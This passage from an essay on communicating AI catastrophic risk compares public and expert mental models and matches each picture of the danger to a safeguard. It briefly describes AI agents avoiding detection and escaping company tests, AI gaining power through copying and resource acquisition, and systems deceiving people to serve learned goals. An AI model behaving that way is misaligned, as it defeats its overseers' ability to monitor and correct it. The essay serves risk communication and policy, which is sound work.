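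One answer is that the advantage needn't be total. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes a position that Stockfish misjudged, yet Stockfish still easily beats every human player. Another is that an AI could gain pieces during the game. According to Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, AI systems no cleverer than people could win if they came to rival humanity in numbers and resources. Both answers are plausible, but the second describes a familiar mechanism that relies on copying and resource acquisition.

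Lawmakers have a more practical complaint. In 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that advanced AI had left him "freaked out". A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he said he would need to know what threat or harm a law was meant to stop, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*.

Advocates can reply that companies should bear the burden of proof. García Martínez tells parliamentarians that the makers of bridges, drugs and aircraft have to demonstrate safety first, and 87% of Britons in a YouGov poll for ControlAI wanted AI developers to do the same. But aviation regulators know how aircraft fail and test for those failures, so a rule requiring proof that AI is safe soon needs a list of ways it could be unsafe. An argument that doesn't explain how AI would cause a catastrophe best supports a broad limit on training the most capable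 systems, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares want. It is much less useful for drafting rules for DNA suppliers.

### Let the public change the experts' priorities

Brauner and colleagues warn of "Procrustean AI", which would force people to fit systems designed around experts' values, as Procrustes in Greek myth stretched his guests or cut them down to fit his bed. They recommend transparency and public participation in AI development and policy, so that lay concerns count as evidence about what matters.

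Experts may be underrating some public concerns. The German public tended to expect AI to cause personal loneliness within ten years (+26 on a scale from −100 to +100), while experts tended not to (−22). The public also expected AI to make society lazy (+27), while experts were close to neutral (−4). Neither harm is a catastrophe in itself, but both resemble the slowly growing dependence on AI that *Gradual Disempowerment* treats as a possible route to one.

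Some critics would go further than participation. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that AI is already destructive, and that overstating its abilities has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. These critics care about everyday harms for their own sake and would presumably object to using them to introduce the topic of extinction.

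A sceptic can reply that an agency guided by American public opinion in the 1980s would have neglected radon. Public concern can't settle whether a novice could grow a virus with a chatbot's help, or whether an AI system could hide from its developers. Brauner and colleagues themselves say the public's expectations could lead to excessive regulation.

Communicators should separate technical questions from questions of value. Specialists know more about whether a step in a pathway would work, and they should not adjust their estimates to match a poll. But they have no special authority over how bad it would be to lose control gradually, or how much convenience is worth giving up to avoid it. People outside the field also know how a safeguard would affect their own work, just as the Kenyan shoppers knew what they would refuse to buy. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a survey that again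 found people who build AI more optimistic than the public, recommends that the public learn more about the technology and that practitioners talk more with people outside the industry.

### Which safeguard each picture supports

People support safeguards that would stop the danger they have in mind. The table lists six ideas of the danger and the safeguard that makes sense for each.

| Picture of the danger | Safeguard it makes sensible | What that safeguard does little about |
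|---|---|---|
| A single machine turns on people | An off switch | Copies on computers that nobody has identified |
| Someone uses a chatbot to make a virus | Suppliers screen orders for genetic material | AI systems that break into networks |
| Criminals or hostile states get a powerful hacking tool | Limits on who can use the strongest models | Models whose files anyone can already download |
| AI agents slip out of a company's tests | Security rules for AI companies, including monitoring and incident reports | Customers who misuse a released model |
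| AI systems build stronger successors | Limits on training | Harm from models that already exist |
| Employers replace their staff with AI | Job protection | Nearly every route to mass death |

Specialists usually want several safeguards at once. Axios reports that RAND has outlined nine measures against AI-assisted biological weapons alone. Someone who pictures only one kind of catastrophe can easily think that the safeguard against it is enough.

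An "off switch" can mean different policies. In Engagious' dial tests, the "kill switch" was something each company would have to build for emergencies. In March 2026, 11 British MPs from three parties proposed giving a minister the power to shut down data centres or AI models in a catastrophic emergency. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* says the House of Commons had yet to consider the proposal. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also prioritises an off switch in the near term, separately from its call for a long halt to progress towards superintelligence. The blogger supports the switch but thinks a halt would be expensive and risky. A voter who pictures one machine with a plug may assume that all these switches already exist and see no reason to pay for them.

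Politicians responding to the same events can also favor different safeguards. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that after the break-in at Hugging Face, Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions about the attack and OpenAI's response, and called the company's test "reckless". Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly. Hawley's questions concern how a company ran its test, which points towards security rules, while Sanders' bill would limit the technology itself.

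### Whether support has gone to the wrong safeguard

A mismatch could do harm in two ways. People might put effort into a measure that doesn't reduce the main danger, as climate interviewees who blamed aerosol cans might have done by giving up hairspray. They might also believe that an existing safeguard works. A parliamentarian told García Martínez that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, the board would stop it. The parliamentarian understood that AI could be dangerous but was relying on a weak safeguard.

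Apart from such anecdotes, there is little evidence that this has happened on any scale, and some evidence against it. In Engagious' focus groups, for instance, support for the six measures didn't depend on fearing catastrophe. But participants didn't have to give anything up to support all six. None of the measures concerned genetic material, so the tests don't show whether people would back a safeguard that seems irrelevant until someone explains the missing step.

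Jain's poll hints that support follows visible harm. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but they did not oppose bans in software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries already most exposed to AI. They would also support a jobs guarantee or a basic income if AI caused the widespread problems people fear. These are sensible responses to unemployment, but none of them would make an AI system easier to control. The poll doesn't establish whether people want them instead of controls on AI or in addition to them.

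A proper test would give people different accounts of the danger and then ask them to divide a fixed budget among the safeguards in the table. If people who read about unemployment spent nothing on DNA screening, the mismatch would matter a great deal for policy. If everyone spread the money evenly, communicators could worry less about which danger people have in mind.

### What specialists have to leave out

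Writers can usually fix a vague warning by adding detail, but in biology some of that detail would help an attacker. A writer can't responsibly name the most suitable pathogen, explain how to fix a failed experiment, or list the questions that got past a chatbot's refusals. Making a step-by-step scenario more convincing to a sceptical biologist would also make it more useful to a would-be terrorist.

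Citizens need different information from attackers. To judge a screening rule, people have to know that an attacker must obtain genetic material, that much of it comes from commercial suppliers, and that a supplier can refuse an order. None of this helps an attacker, who already knows where to get the material. Communicators can describe who acts, in what order and where someone could intervene, without explaining how to carry out each step.

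Arguing that a safeguard is too weak is harder, because an advocate for stricter screening has to show that the present checks fail, and naming a supplier with poor checks would tell attackers where to order. Software researchers partly solve this problem by telling the owner about a flaw privately and publishing after the repair. A weakness in biology may take years to fix or have no fix, so specialists may be able to offer no more than a private briefing for regulators, followed by a public summary without names.

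Secrecy also makes them less credible, since people have to accept a frightening claim from someone who won't show the evidence. Outside reviewers can help by examining all the evidence and publishing a judgement. So can experiments like the laboratory trial with novices, which could report its results in detail because it used a harmless virus.

These limits are much looser for loss of control. Wijk and colleagues could quote what the agents at OpenAI wrote as they worked, although detailed accounts of how agents avoid detection may end up in later models' training data. The public will therefore tend to hear concrete stories about escaped agents and vague ones about engineered disease, regardless of which is the greater danger. Communicators should say plainly that they are withholding something and why, or people may mistake the vagueness for a lack of evidence.

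### When the warning sounds like a film

Loss of control has the opposite problem, because there is plenty of detail but it sounds invented. Trippenbach and colleagues think films help people imagine a takeover but also make it seem like superhero fiction. Engagious admitted in its August script that the subject sounds like a Hollywood film, and participants still found the danger plausible, so acknowledging the resemblance at least doesn't ruin a message.

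People also suspect the motives of those who warn about AI. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that warnings of extinction advertise the technology's power. When Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, many people called it either a public-relations blunder or fear marketing ahead of the company's stock market launch, according to Axios. García Martínez responds to this suspicion by pointing to people with no such motive, such as retired scientists and employees who were willing to give up valuable shares to speak.

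Probability estimates add to the confusion. According to Axios, people inside an AI company can use "a 10% chance of doom" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas an airline passenger who heard there was a 10% chance of a crash would leave the plane. Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the risk at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such an estimate is making a wild guess. A communicator who quotes his figure should probably quote that remark too.

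The most persuasive image can also mislead. A parliamentary staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. García Martínez jokes that a robot doing a backflip conveys what is coming better than any polished pitch. She may well be right, but the image also gives the impression that an AI needs a body to be dangerous, which someone will later have to correct.

### Steps that suit all four positions

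Communicators should first find out what their readers believe by asking open questions, as mental-models interviewers do. García Martínez advises something similar in conversation. When somebody says "that won't happen", she asks why, and the answer may be trust in company boards. From such answers, a teacher learns which step of the argument people are missing, a campaigner learns which harms they care about, and a specialist learns something about their values. Even someone who prefers not to specify how a catastrophe would happen needs to know whether listeners picture a machine that can be unplugged.

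Communicators should also address early the assumption that a dangerous AI must be conscious or evil. It may be enough to explain in one sentence that a system can deceive people simply because deception serves the goal it has learned. Plain words help, since readers may not know terms such as "frontier system" or "jailbreak".

Communicators should pair each warning with a safeguard and state what that safeguard doesn't cover. When discussing jobs, they can say that retraining would not prevent a cyberattack. When discussing an off switch, they can say that somebody has to notice the problem before using it. They should also suggest a next step. García Martínez now raises possible actions earlier in the conversation, after one parliamentarian stopped her halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

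Real events are useful if communicators include the dull parts, such as the test that the agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass. Communicators should also make the same argument to every audience. García Martínez expected to need different approaches for different parties but found that a lawmaker's background mattered more, and she warns against making arguments that others can't repeat.

Finally, communicators should test the draft, as the mental-models method recommends, by checking whether readers can still explain a few days later who would cause the harm, how it would happen and who could stop it. Politicians need to be able to give the same explanation when a constituent asks why they signed something. Communicators shouldn't abandon a message over a handful of reactions, as the staffers' confident advice about the word "extinction" showed, but if most readers describe a robot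 uprising after reading about stolen passwords, the draft needs more work.
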